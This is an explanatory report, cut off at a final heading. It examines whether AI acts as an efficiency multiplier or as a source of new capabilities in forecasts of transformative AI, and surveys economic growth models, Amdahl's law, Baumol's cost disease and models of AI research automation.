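# Efficiency multipliers and new capabilities in forecasts of transformative AI

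## What separates faster work from new kinds of work

Forecasts of transformative AI are predictions about whether and when AI will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of them rest on a judgment about how AI affects work. AI can be an efficiency multiplier, which lets people get more of an existing output from the same inputs, or get the same output faster or cheaper. It can also bring a new capability, which lets people do something they could not do before at any price they would have paid.

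Two forecasts in Steve Newman's *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025) differ on this point. Newman, a programmer who co-founded Google Docs, also posted them on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

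His slow scenario is the slowest he could argue for without a catastrophe or a deliberate pause. AI improves mainly at self-contained problems with clear right answers. People learn to separate such problems from the rest of their work and give them to AI. This raises efficiency in much of the economy, but the rest of each job takes as long as before, which limits the total gain. With a few exceptions, as in biology, AI does not open up "radically new ways of getting things done". Researchers at the AI companies work about twice as fast. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the overall order of things is still recognisable.

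In the fast scenario, the same tools speed up AI development itself. AI companies learn to generate their own training data, computing power also substitutes for human talent, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Even so, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a good deal of luck with breakthroughs as well.

The fast scenario forecasts new capabilities, but a good part of it is efficiency gains too. Newman describes a middle period in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but still poor at tasks such as setting a research agenda. Human creativity still limits the whole process, however much the other steps improve. The companies get past this limit by running far more experiments than before, some of which lead to unexpected discoveries. Both scenarios therefore include an efficiency multiplier, but they differ on whether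 it leads to new capabilities.

Readers on LessWrong argued over that step. One commenter thought it could be enough for AI to do fairly routine engineering very quickly and cheaply, and that this might multiply the labour going into AI research by ten. Another replied that progress depends on picking the right idea out of many, which takes senior researchers' judgment and expensive full-scale experiments, so AI short of AGI might double the speed at most. Newman's view has since shifted a little. In *Hyperproductivity*, published in November 2025, Newman (2025) looked at small teams that use AI tools to improve their AI tools. He still expected full automation of software engineering to be years away, but called his confidence "shaken, but not yet broken". In 2026, *When AI builds itself* placed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, somewhere between the two scenarios, with AI already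 speeding up the company's AI development but not yet able to design and develop its own successor unaided.

### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, both world wars, or the later waves of technology known as the second and third industrial revolutions.

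LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes that "transformative AI" refers to effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" refers to what a system can do. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, studies AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not account for) to at least three to five times its historical average. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* also uses observed economic impact as its criterion, because any list of tasks drawn up in advance may leave out tasks that turn out to matter.

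Under any of these definitions, AI could become transformative through a large enough efficiency multiplier or through a new capability. But productivity statistics are better suited to measuring multipliers, and someone who watches only those statistics could entirely miss a change like the one nuclear weapons brought. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations without spreading through the economy as electricity did. They therefore propose three levels: "narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons did; "transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did; and "radically transformative" AI brings change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This report uses Open Philanthropy's definition, which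 corresponds to the top level.

### The reservation price test

A buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay for something. Comparing the user's reservation price for a job with what the job cost before AI gives a way to classify any use of AI. If the job cost less than the reservation price, the user was already getting it done, and AI is a multiplier. If it cost more, the user went without, and AI has brought a new capability. Jobs that nobody could do at any price also count as new capabilities, as if their old cost were infinite.

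Suppose translating a book costs $10,000, and 100 books a year are worth that much to their publishers. If AI produces translations of the same quality for $500, translating those 100 books costs $50,000 instead of $1 million. About 5,000 other books also become worth translating, because their publishers would have paid $600 or $3,000 but not $10,000.

The translation process has changed only in price, but 5,000 of the 5,100 translations, or 98%, would not otherwise exist. Buyers also found new uses for artificial light when it became cheap. By the test, the same price cut is a multiplier for 100 publishers and a new capability for 5,000. Someone can therefore deny that AI does anything new by pointing to the process, or insist that it does by pointing to the books in the shops, without getting any facts wrong.

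The value of those 5,000 books depends on how much their buyers would have been willing to pay. A publisher gains the difference between what it would have paid and what it pays now, which is at most the price cut of $9,500. The 100 old customers gain that in full, for a total of $950,000. The 5,000 newcomers each gain less, because none of them would have paid $10,000, so the total gain for old and new customers is below $48.5 million. If the most that newcomers would have paid is spread evenly between $500 and $10,000, the total is about $24.7 million. If every newcomer would have paid at most $600, it is $1.45 million.

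Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, work this out in general, with hours in place of dollars. If the cost of a task falls from *t₀* to *t₁*, and people do it *x₀* times before and *x₁* times after, then:

(*t₀* − *t₁*) · *x₀* ≤ value gained ≤ (*t₀* − *t₁*) · *x₁*

Both limits rest on revealed preference, the method of inferring what people value from what they choose at given prices. People could have kept their old mix of work and saved on it, so they gain at least that saving. They could also have chosen the new mix at the old prices but didn't, so they gain at most the saving on the new mix. The exact gain is the area under the demand curve between the two prices. The formula assumes that people choose well and that an hour of leisure is always worth the same to them, and neither assumption is quite true.

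The limits can be far apart even in a modest example. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, imagines an engineer who takes one hour to write a document and five to write a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). AI cuts the pull request to one hour. The engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between the two tasks, so daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. AI would speed up the old day's work by 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 200%. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 124%.

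METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it easy. For example, one of the two economists who wrote *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort, but not by enough. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes. The economists still consider the gain in value modest, because he had written almost no personal software before, which is evidence that he did not want it very much.

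When a publisher turns down a $10,000 translation, the refusal suggests that the translation is worth less than $10,000 to that publisher. No one could have bought a drug that no one knew how to make, so the lack of earlier buyers is not evidence about its value and sets no upper limit on the gain. Some new capabilities are newly affordable and others are newly possible, and a count of new activity that combines the two is weak evidence of how much that activity is worth.

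Cunningham's (2026) *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* makes a similar distinction between types of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. He pictures several people, each of whom can do certain tasks more cheaply than the others. A knowledge-sharing model matches the best of them at each task, which gives everyone access to the best human performance but nothing beyond it. A knowledge-creating model does some tasks better or more cheaply than any of them. Models that learn from human judgment tend toward sharing. He argues that creating becomes more likely when developers train models on real-world results, for instance by checking whether a program runs faster. He treats the two types as ends of a continuum.

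### Border cases

Quality complicates the distinction because the output can change along with the time needed to produce it. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares language models to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, while ordinary cars get no cheaper. In his example, he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand. That is a roughly hundredfold speed-up, and on paper he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would not have done most of the reviews without ChatGPT, so he puts the real gain far lower.

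The test still works for quality if the comparison is with the best that money could already buy, not with what a particular user had. Suppose a publisher who used to get a rough machine translation for $500 now gets one as good as a $10,000 translation. The better translation was already for sale, so its price has fallen, though it may be a new capability for a publisher who could not afford it before. If the AI translation were better than any human translator could produce, there would be no earlier price to compare, and the capability would be new for everyone.

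A gain in speed can also create a new capability when there is a deadline. A novel loses little if its translation takes four months, but a negotiator who must answer a foreign draft by morning cannot use a translation that arrives next week. Sometimes money buys speed, since forty translators can each take a chapter, and then the test should use the rush price. Other work can't be divided this way because each step needs the result of the one before. If no amount of money could have met the deadline, a speed-up that meets it is a new capability. Forecasts that record only percentage speed-ups will miss this, because a 30% gain can matter enormously if it makes the deadline achievable, and a 300% gain may not matter at all if it doesn't.

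In some cases, many inexpensive attempts can replace one good one. Newman lists the ability to take a thousand attempts at a problem among the strengths that might make up for AI's weaknesses. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always will. An AI that usually fails can therefore become reliable just because its attempts are inexpensive enough to repeat many times.

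Repeated attempts at a problem help only if someone can easily recognise a successful one, each attempt has some chance of success, and the attempts really differ. Success is easy to recognise for a program that has to pass a test and hard for a marketing plan. Cunningham's distinction between knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models affects how much repetition helps. One question to a knowledge-sharing model is enough to learn what an expert would think, and asking the same question a hundred more times adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on one problem if the answer is useful widely enough.

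Liu Xiaopai, a Chinese programmer whom Newman discusses, has Claude think up 10,000 names for a new product and check which web addresses are available while he sleeps. He says this was impossible before. At a minute a name, doing it by hand would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. A company with a large naming budget could have paid for that if it cared enough, but it wasn't feasible for one man launching one small product after another.

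### Task, firm and economy

Whether Liu's business looks like faster work or a new kind of work also depends on the level of analysis. For each task he does, AI is mostly a multiplier, since people wrote code, chose names and tested software before. As a firm, the business is more unusual. Liu works mostly alone, has one or two dozen products that bring in revenue, and reports a profit of more than $1 million a year, while a typical startup needs many people to build and maintain a single product. In the economy as a whole, he adds some small software products to the many that already exist.

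The same is true of the translation example. The translator spends less time on each page. A small press that could never afford foreign books can now publish them, which is a new line of business for that press but not for its larger rivals. The country already had translated books and now has 51 times as many. That increase may still be a change in kind for readers if whole literatures were missing from their language. It would barely register in national income, because total spending on translation rises from $1 million to $2.55 million.

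Conversely, a capability that is new at the task level can produce only a modest gain for a company or an economy. Newman doubts that Windows and Office would be ten times better if Microsoft's engineers worked ten times faster. He also warns that teams like Liu's choose work that suits their tools, mostly small, new projects, so their results may not carry over to large, old ones. *What will be left for us to work on?* describes four stages between a technology and its effects: models gain capabilities, companies build products on them, early users work out how to use the products, and organisations slowly restructure around them. On that account, the last stage takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. If that is right, an economy can show only modest efficiency gains for years after models have become capable of something new, and a forecaster who looks only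 at the economy would wrongly classify the models as an efficiency multiplier.

### New for whom, at what price, compared with what

Neither label means much until the forecaster says whether something is new to one publisher, the whole trade or humanity. Claims about jobs can often use the narrowest sense, while claims about scientific progress need something new to humanity. The narrow sense is often enough for jobs because a firm that becomes able to do its own translating stops hiring translators.

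Deciding whether work is new or only faster also requires a set price, which has to include the waiting, the checking and the bill for the AI. Newman reports that some of the most aggressive users spend thousands of dollars a day on AI, and that operating costs fall by a factor of ten or more each year. Work that a small firm can't afford at $5,000 a day may be an ordinary expense a year later, at $500 a day, so any such judgment needs a date as well.

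What would have happened without AI is the hardest to establish, because many things were already improving. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, points out that hundreds of measures of cost-efficiency, from corn yields to transistor density, have improved for decades, and proposes looking for AI's effect as an acceleration of those trends. For everyday tasks, he suggests a more direct check, which is to ask people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or to add an artificial delay to the AI tool, such as a few minutes of puzzles, and see which tasks they drop.

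If AI makes a discovery that people would have made three years later, it has saved three years, and on a long enough view it was a multiplier. If people would never have made the discovery, AI has added something to what humanity can do. Cunningham expects firms to race to patent things that somebody would have found anyway, but no experiment can identify which discoveries those are, because nobody can rerun the same years without AI.

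## What economic models say about speeding up part of a process

In Newman's slow scenario, the parts of a job that AI cannot do limit the gain from the parts that it can. Computer designers have a formula for this limit, named after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. Amdahl's law applies to any job whose parts must all get done. If a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction *p* of it becomes *s* times faster while the rest stays the same, the new time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Therefore:

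speed-up of the whole job = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If 60% of a job becomes 10 times faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so the whole job is 2.2 times faster. Making the same 60% 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only to 2.46, and no improvement in that part can raise it above 1/0.4 = 2.5. Extending the tenfold improvement to 90% of the job makes the whole job 5.3 times faster. Once AI is fairly fast at the tasks it can perform, a forecast depends mostly on the automated task share, the fraction of tasks in the process that AI can perform.

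The limit from Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. METR's engineer does the old day's work 67% faster, and could do it at most 100% faster even if pull requests took no time. But the engineer also writes more pull requests, so the value of a day's work rises by 124%, which exceeds that limit.

How much people gain by changing the mix depends on how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. Below 1 the inputs are complements, which need each other, and above 1 they are substitutes. Economists often put it into a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output, of the following kind:

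*Y* = [*a* · *X₁*^*r* + (1 − *a*) · *X₂*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, *X₁* and *X₂* are the inputs, and *a* is the weight on *X₁*. The elasticity, σ, stays the same however much of each input there is. If the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and *X₁* rises tenfold, the effect on output depends on σ. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its starting level. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is ½ and output rises to 4.3 times its starting level.

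With an unlimited supply of *X₁*, output at most doubles if the inputs are complements and grows without limit if they are substitutes. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with the weight *a* in place of *p*.

The function can also represent a new capability. If σ is below 1 and there is no *X₁*, output is zero however much *X₂* there is, so the first unit of *X₁* makes production possible. Growth models rarely use this feature because they start from an economy in which people already perform every task.

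### Baumol's cost disease and Hulten's theorem

When inputs are complements, spending shifts toward whichever input improves least. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s, and live music is the standard example. Performing a string quartet by Beethoven takes as many players and minutes as it did in the composer's time, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

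Suppose an economy uses half its labour in factories and half in nursing, and people always want factory goods and nursing care in the same proportion. If factories become ten times as productive, nursing ends up with 91% of the labour, and output per worker rises to 1.8 times its original level. A second tenfold improvement in factories adds only another 9%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that spending on it fell as a share of income even as its use grew enormously, as one would expect if computing and the rest of the economy are complements.

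The elasticity hardly matters for small improvements, because they barely change each activity's weight, which is its sales as a share of total output. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving multiplied by that activity's weight. If legal work has a weight of 1% and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy becomes 0.1% more productive.

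A large improvement in one part of an economy changes that part's share of spending, unless the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Extending Hulten's theorem to large improvements assumes the shares stay fixed, so it is accurate only in that case. For a tenfold improvement in half of an economy, the extension gives a 3.2-fold gain in output. The gain is 1.8-fold if the two halves are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, and 4.3-fold if they are substitutes with an elasticity of 2.

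### Acemoglu's forecast and what it left out

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies Hulten's theorem to AI. It estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-service agents suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of a task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

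Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates the argument with copywriters, who are about 0.17% of American workers, and health care workers, who are about 13%. AI can already write fluent marketing copy, but in Acemoglu's view nursing is hard to automate because it depends on context and relationships and has no clear measure of success.

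Some economists accepted the method but disputed the numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. The method multiplies a few uncertain fractions together, so modest disagreements about each can change the result a lot. The savings figures also came from early chatbots, and stronger models might save more on each task or make AI worth using on more tasks.

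Another objection is that Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. This seems to matter less, at least for moderate forecasts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared the approximation with an exact solution of their model. In a scenario where AI performs 12% of the work, the approximation gives a productivity gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%.

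The theorem's most serious omission is new goods. It weights each saving by existing spending, so a good that does not yet exist gets no weight, and one that is too expensive for most buyers gets too little. In the translation example, the theorem counts only the old customers' saving of $950,000, but the true gain could be many times larger, depending on how much the new customers would be willing to pay. A defender of a forecast like Acemoglu's can argue that most of what AI makes newly affordable is worth little more to its buyers than the new price. That may well be true of personal apps, but it seems implausible for a cure for a common disease.

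Acemoglu discussed new tasks and warned that some, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, could make people worse off while adding to GDP. GDP can also miss benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that several more decades of healthy life could be worth more to people than anything AI does for economic growth.

### Automating old tasks and creating new ones

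Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already built a family of models that separates automation from the creation of new tasks. The models place every task in the economy on a line, ordered by how well machines do it compared with people. Automation moves the border between machine and human tasks, so that machines take over tasks people used to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. New tasks that people do better than machines join the human end of the line, while old automated tasks drop off the other end. This gives work back to people, which they call reinstatement. Automation lowers labour's share of income even when it saves very little money, because the whole wage bill for the task goes to the owners of the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces many workers for a small gain in productivity.

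Korinek and colleagues include new human tasks in their scenarios as a ratio to automated ones. In their middle scenario, AI performs 12% of the work that people did before and takes over three-quarters of that outright, or 9%. One new human task appears for every four that people lose, a ratio of 0.25, so people get 2.25% back. Their mildest scenario uses a ratio of 0.5, which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated from past data.

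These new tasks change who earns the income but add nothing to output, because they cost as much as the remaining human tasks and do not increase the variety of goods. A "new task" in this model is new work for people rather than a new capability for the economy. For example, data entry was a new task in this sense when offices got computers, whether or not it let those offices do anything new.

Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because of the elasticity of substitution. An additional variety of good raises output if goods are substitutes, because people have more to choose from, but an additional task could easily reduce output if tasks are complements, because it is another potential bottleneck. Their model therefore has a fixed set of tasks that people have always done, with new procedures for doing them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand,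 then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

In a model like this, every invention counts as a cheaper way to do something old. That works quite well for farming but less well for antibiotics, where the old task would have to be something like "treat the infection" and the old procedure usually failed. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new varieties of goods, but it was much more complicated and led to many of the same predictions, and they left it for future work. Their forecasts are not evidence that new capabilities won't matter, since the model doesn't represent them separately.

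A few models address which kind of invention AI encourages. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms invent by combining existing ideas, and combinations of distant ideas are riskier but lead to more radical products. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace each new product sooner, so a firm has less time to profit from a radical one. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms in the model first aim for more radical inventions, but under some conditions they later return to incremental ones. Whether AI produces faster work or new kinds of work can therefore depend on competition as well as on what the AI can do.

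### Whether the hardest steps hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed case that bottlenecks will slow the effects of AI. In their model, people and machines can replace each other within a task, but the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They infer this value from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7 and should be higher than the elasticity between tasks.

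Businesses automate a task when machines become the cheaper way to do it. At that point machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people. In American business since 1950, they have improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, later productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

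With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by less than 1%. If machines with infinite productivity did half of all human work, which accounts for a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 19%. Jones and Tonetti intend this as a rough stand-in for automating all cognitive work. The 19% figure assumes nothing else changes, so the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, the same production function would give a rise of about 48%, even without additional machines.

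In the full model the set of automated tasks grows. Automation raises output, some of which funds research, and research improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Economists call this a singularity, and in practice it means the model stops being usable at about that date.

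Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same argument with less mathematics. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. Jones also points out, as Conversable Economist reports, that average American income grew by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electrification, antibiotics and the internet don't seem to have changed that long-run rate.

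Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

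In Jones and Tonetti's model, people concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the rest. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by *x* percent a year, this raises the effective productivity of labour by *x*/(1 − σ) percent a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output per person grows at the same rate as long as the split of income between workers and owners is steady. In American business, *x* has averaged about 1.7% since 1950, which gives growth of 2.4% a year if σ is 0.3. In the computer industry, *x* has been about 4%, which gives 5.7%. If AI raised *x* to 20%, the formula would give 29% a year, even though the remaining tasks would be just as hard to replace as before.

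The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast the share of tasks left to people can shrink, and whether past automation is a good guide to it. Jones and Tonetti tie the pace to history, through a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. Davidson and colleagues tie it to recent progress in AI and treat software research as a sector that AI could automate completely. Both models allow for bottlenecks, and both can produce explosive growth.

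The elasticity also has some effect. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of their feedback loop in a single number, and growth explodes when it is above 1. The number is about 1 for business as a whole and 2 for computers. Changing only the elasticity, to 0.5, in their approximate formula gives 1.3 for business as a whole. Their slower forecast is therefore close to the threshold for explosive growth, although even explosive growth can take many decades to arrive.

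Critics of the slow forecast mostly object to its reliance on past data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that companies would aim research at the bottlenecks, where improvements would help most, whereas ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same way. The model also has no separate category for AI ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey adds that 40 years of data can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last few years, but admits that suggesting extensions to the model is far easier than building them. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario from Jones's talk and paper, because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

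Jones and Tonetti's history also has a weakness. Its estimates of the share of tasks businesses had automated in each decade come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed tasks and judged when machines had taken over each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Still, steady growth through a century and a half of major inventions is good evidence that a powerful technology does not automatically speed up growth. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could take over tasks ten times as fast, since no earlier technology did that.

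However, the six-year result starts from full automation of software research, so it cannot show that such automation is near. Trammell and Korinek, in a survey of models in which machines do essentially all work, conclude that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would add to the acceleration but may not produce it alone. If they are right, the acceleration depends largely on when machines can do physical work, such as rewiring a house or caring for a confused patient, and progress in software is an uncertain guide to that.

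### What the 2026 scenarios assume

Korinek and colleagues leave most of these questions open and let the user choose the inputs. Their model runs to 2030, covers only cognitive work, and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Three inputs determine most of the result: the share of human tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, and how much each use lowers the cost of the task. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. The table gives their values for 2030, with tasks weighted by pay and the paper's logarithmic gains converted into cost savings.

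| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI, as a share of all human work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of that work that machines take over outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
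| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. In the extreme one, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, fast enough to double in about five years, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios differ mostly in how much work people do with AI, which varies more than sevenfold, while the saving on each piece of work only about doubles. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all human work. The extreme scenario requires that share to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

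None of the three scenarios involves a new good. AI must become able to do tasks it cannot do today, but people already do all of those tasks, so the economy produces more of what it already makes at a lower cost. Very fast growth can therefore come entirely from an efficiency multiplier, as long as the multiplier reaches enough of the economy.

Korinek also worked on the paper with the six-year singularity, and Jones on the one with the slow acceleration. In this paper, they assume that AI contributes to research only by raising GDP. Research receives a share of GDP that rises slowly, at the same pace with or without AI. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues explain that the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, cannot produce an explosion, and probably understates the effect. Any benefit from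 AI improving itself has to enter through the savings per task, which the user sets by hand.

The difference between 0.6% and a singularity thus comes from what each model includes. Economists can use a model to prove that growth will be fast if machines take over tasks quickly enough, or that it cannot be fast if some essential task always needs people, and to find which inputs a forecast depends on most. But the model cannot establish how quickly machines will take over tasks or whether such an essential task exists, because those are facts about AI and work.

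We may not be able to answer these questions from past growth in time to be useful. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower forecast in three versions: one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, one in which the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, and one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually explodes only in the version with full automation, but the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios separate much sooner, but almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. GDP figures through 2026 fit a future in which AI matters little about as well as they fit the beginning of the extreme scenario.

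## Models of AI research that separate efficiency from capability

Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity starts after AI has fully automated software research. AI companies have not reached that point, so forecasters also want to know whether a software intelligence explosion could begin while people still do part of the research. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the amounts of hardware and human labour held fixed.

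Most earlier models of an intelligence explosion add up all research effort into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, avoids this by splitting AI's contribution into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that are automated. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

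The computing power in this model is inference compute, which is used to run trained AI systems, not to train them. With a fixed number of chips, a gain in efficiency is equivalent to having more AI researchers.

### A worked example

In Tadepalli's model, people can do every research task and AI can do only some. The tasks are complements. Chips multiplied by efficiency give effective compute, *X*, which counts AI labour in units of one human researcher. The company divides its people and chips among the tasks so as to get the most research done. With human labour *L*, automated task share α and elasticity of substitution σ, research output is:

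*R* = [α^(1/σ) · *X*^*r* + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · *L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / [α²/*X* + (1 − α)²/*L*]. If human labour is 1, people working without AI produce 1 unit of research. The table shows how much they produce with AI.

| Automated task share | Effective compute 10 | Effective compute 100 | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
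| 75% | 8.4 | 14.7 | 16 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 55.2 | 100 |

With half the tasks automated, ten times as much effective compute raises output only from 3.6 to 4.0. Output cannot exceed 4 at this level of automation, because researchers freed from the automated half move to the other half and double the labour per task there. If labour per task stayed the same, output could at most double, as in Amdahl's law. Raising the automated share to 75% increases output to 8.4, far more than extra compute would.

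At a 90% share, efficiency matters more than new capabilities. A tenfold gain in efficiency, which barely raises output at a 50% share, multiplies it by five. Automating the remaining tasks would add almost nothing, because ten AI researchers and one human can do at most the work of 11 researchers, and output is already 10.99. It would also spread the same chips more thinly. Once the share passes 10/11, or about 91%, the human researchers do best by going back to some of the tasks that AI can do, and only efficiency can raise output further.

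### What an explosion requires

Better AI technology raises both capability and efficiency, which speeds up research and so improves the technology further. But each improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Progress can keep accelerating only if every doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the resources for the next round.

Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires each doubling of research effort to more than double both effective compute and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on output. The number of doublings of effective compute per doubling of research effort is the efficiency returns, and the same number for the ceiling is the capability returns, so both must be above 1. In the long run, the lower one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

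If only efficiency improves fast enough, Baumol's cost disease sets in, and if only capability does, a fixed population of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks, so neither can make up for the other. The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so the model never reaches full automation, but it can still produce an explosion if the share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli's terms do not match the distinction between efficiency multipliers and new capabilities. If a model starts writing better code for the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought made the case for a software intelligence explosion, count it as capability. In Tadepalli's model, capability rises when AI takes over work that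 researchers were already doing, which gives the company a cheaper way to get existing work done. If an AI chose research directions better than any human, Tadepalli would count this as an efficiency gain. By the reservation price test, it would be the most novel thing AI could do for research, because no company could have bought that judgment before at any price.

### Time horizons as a stand-in for the task share

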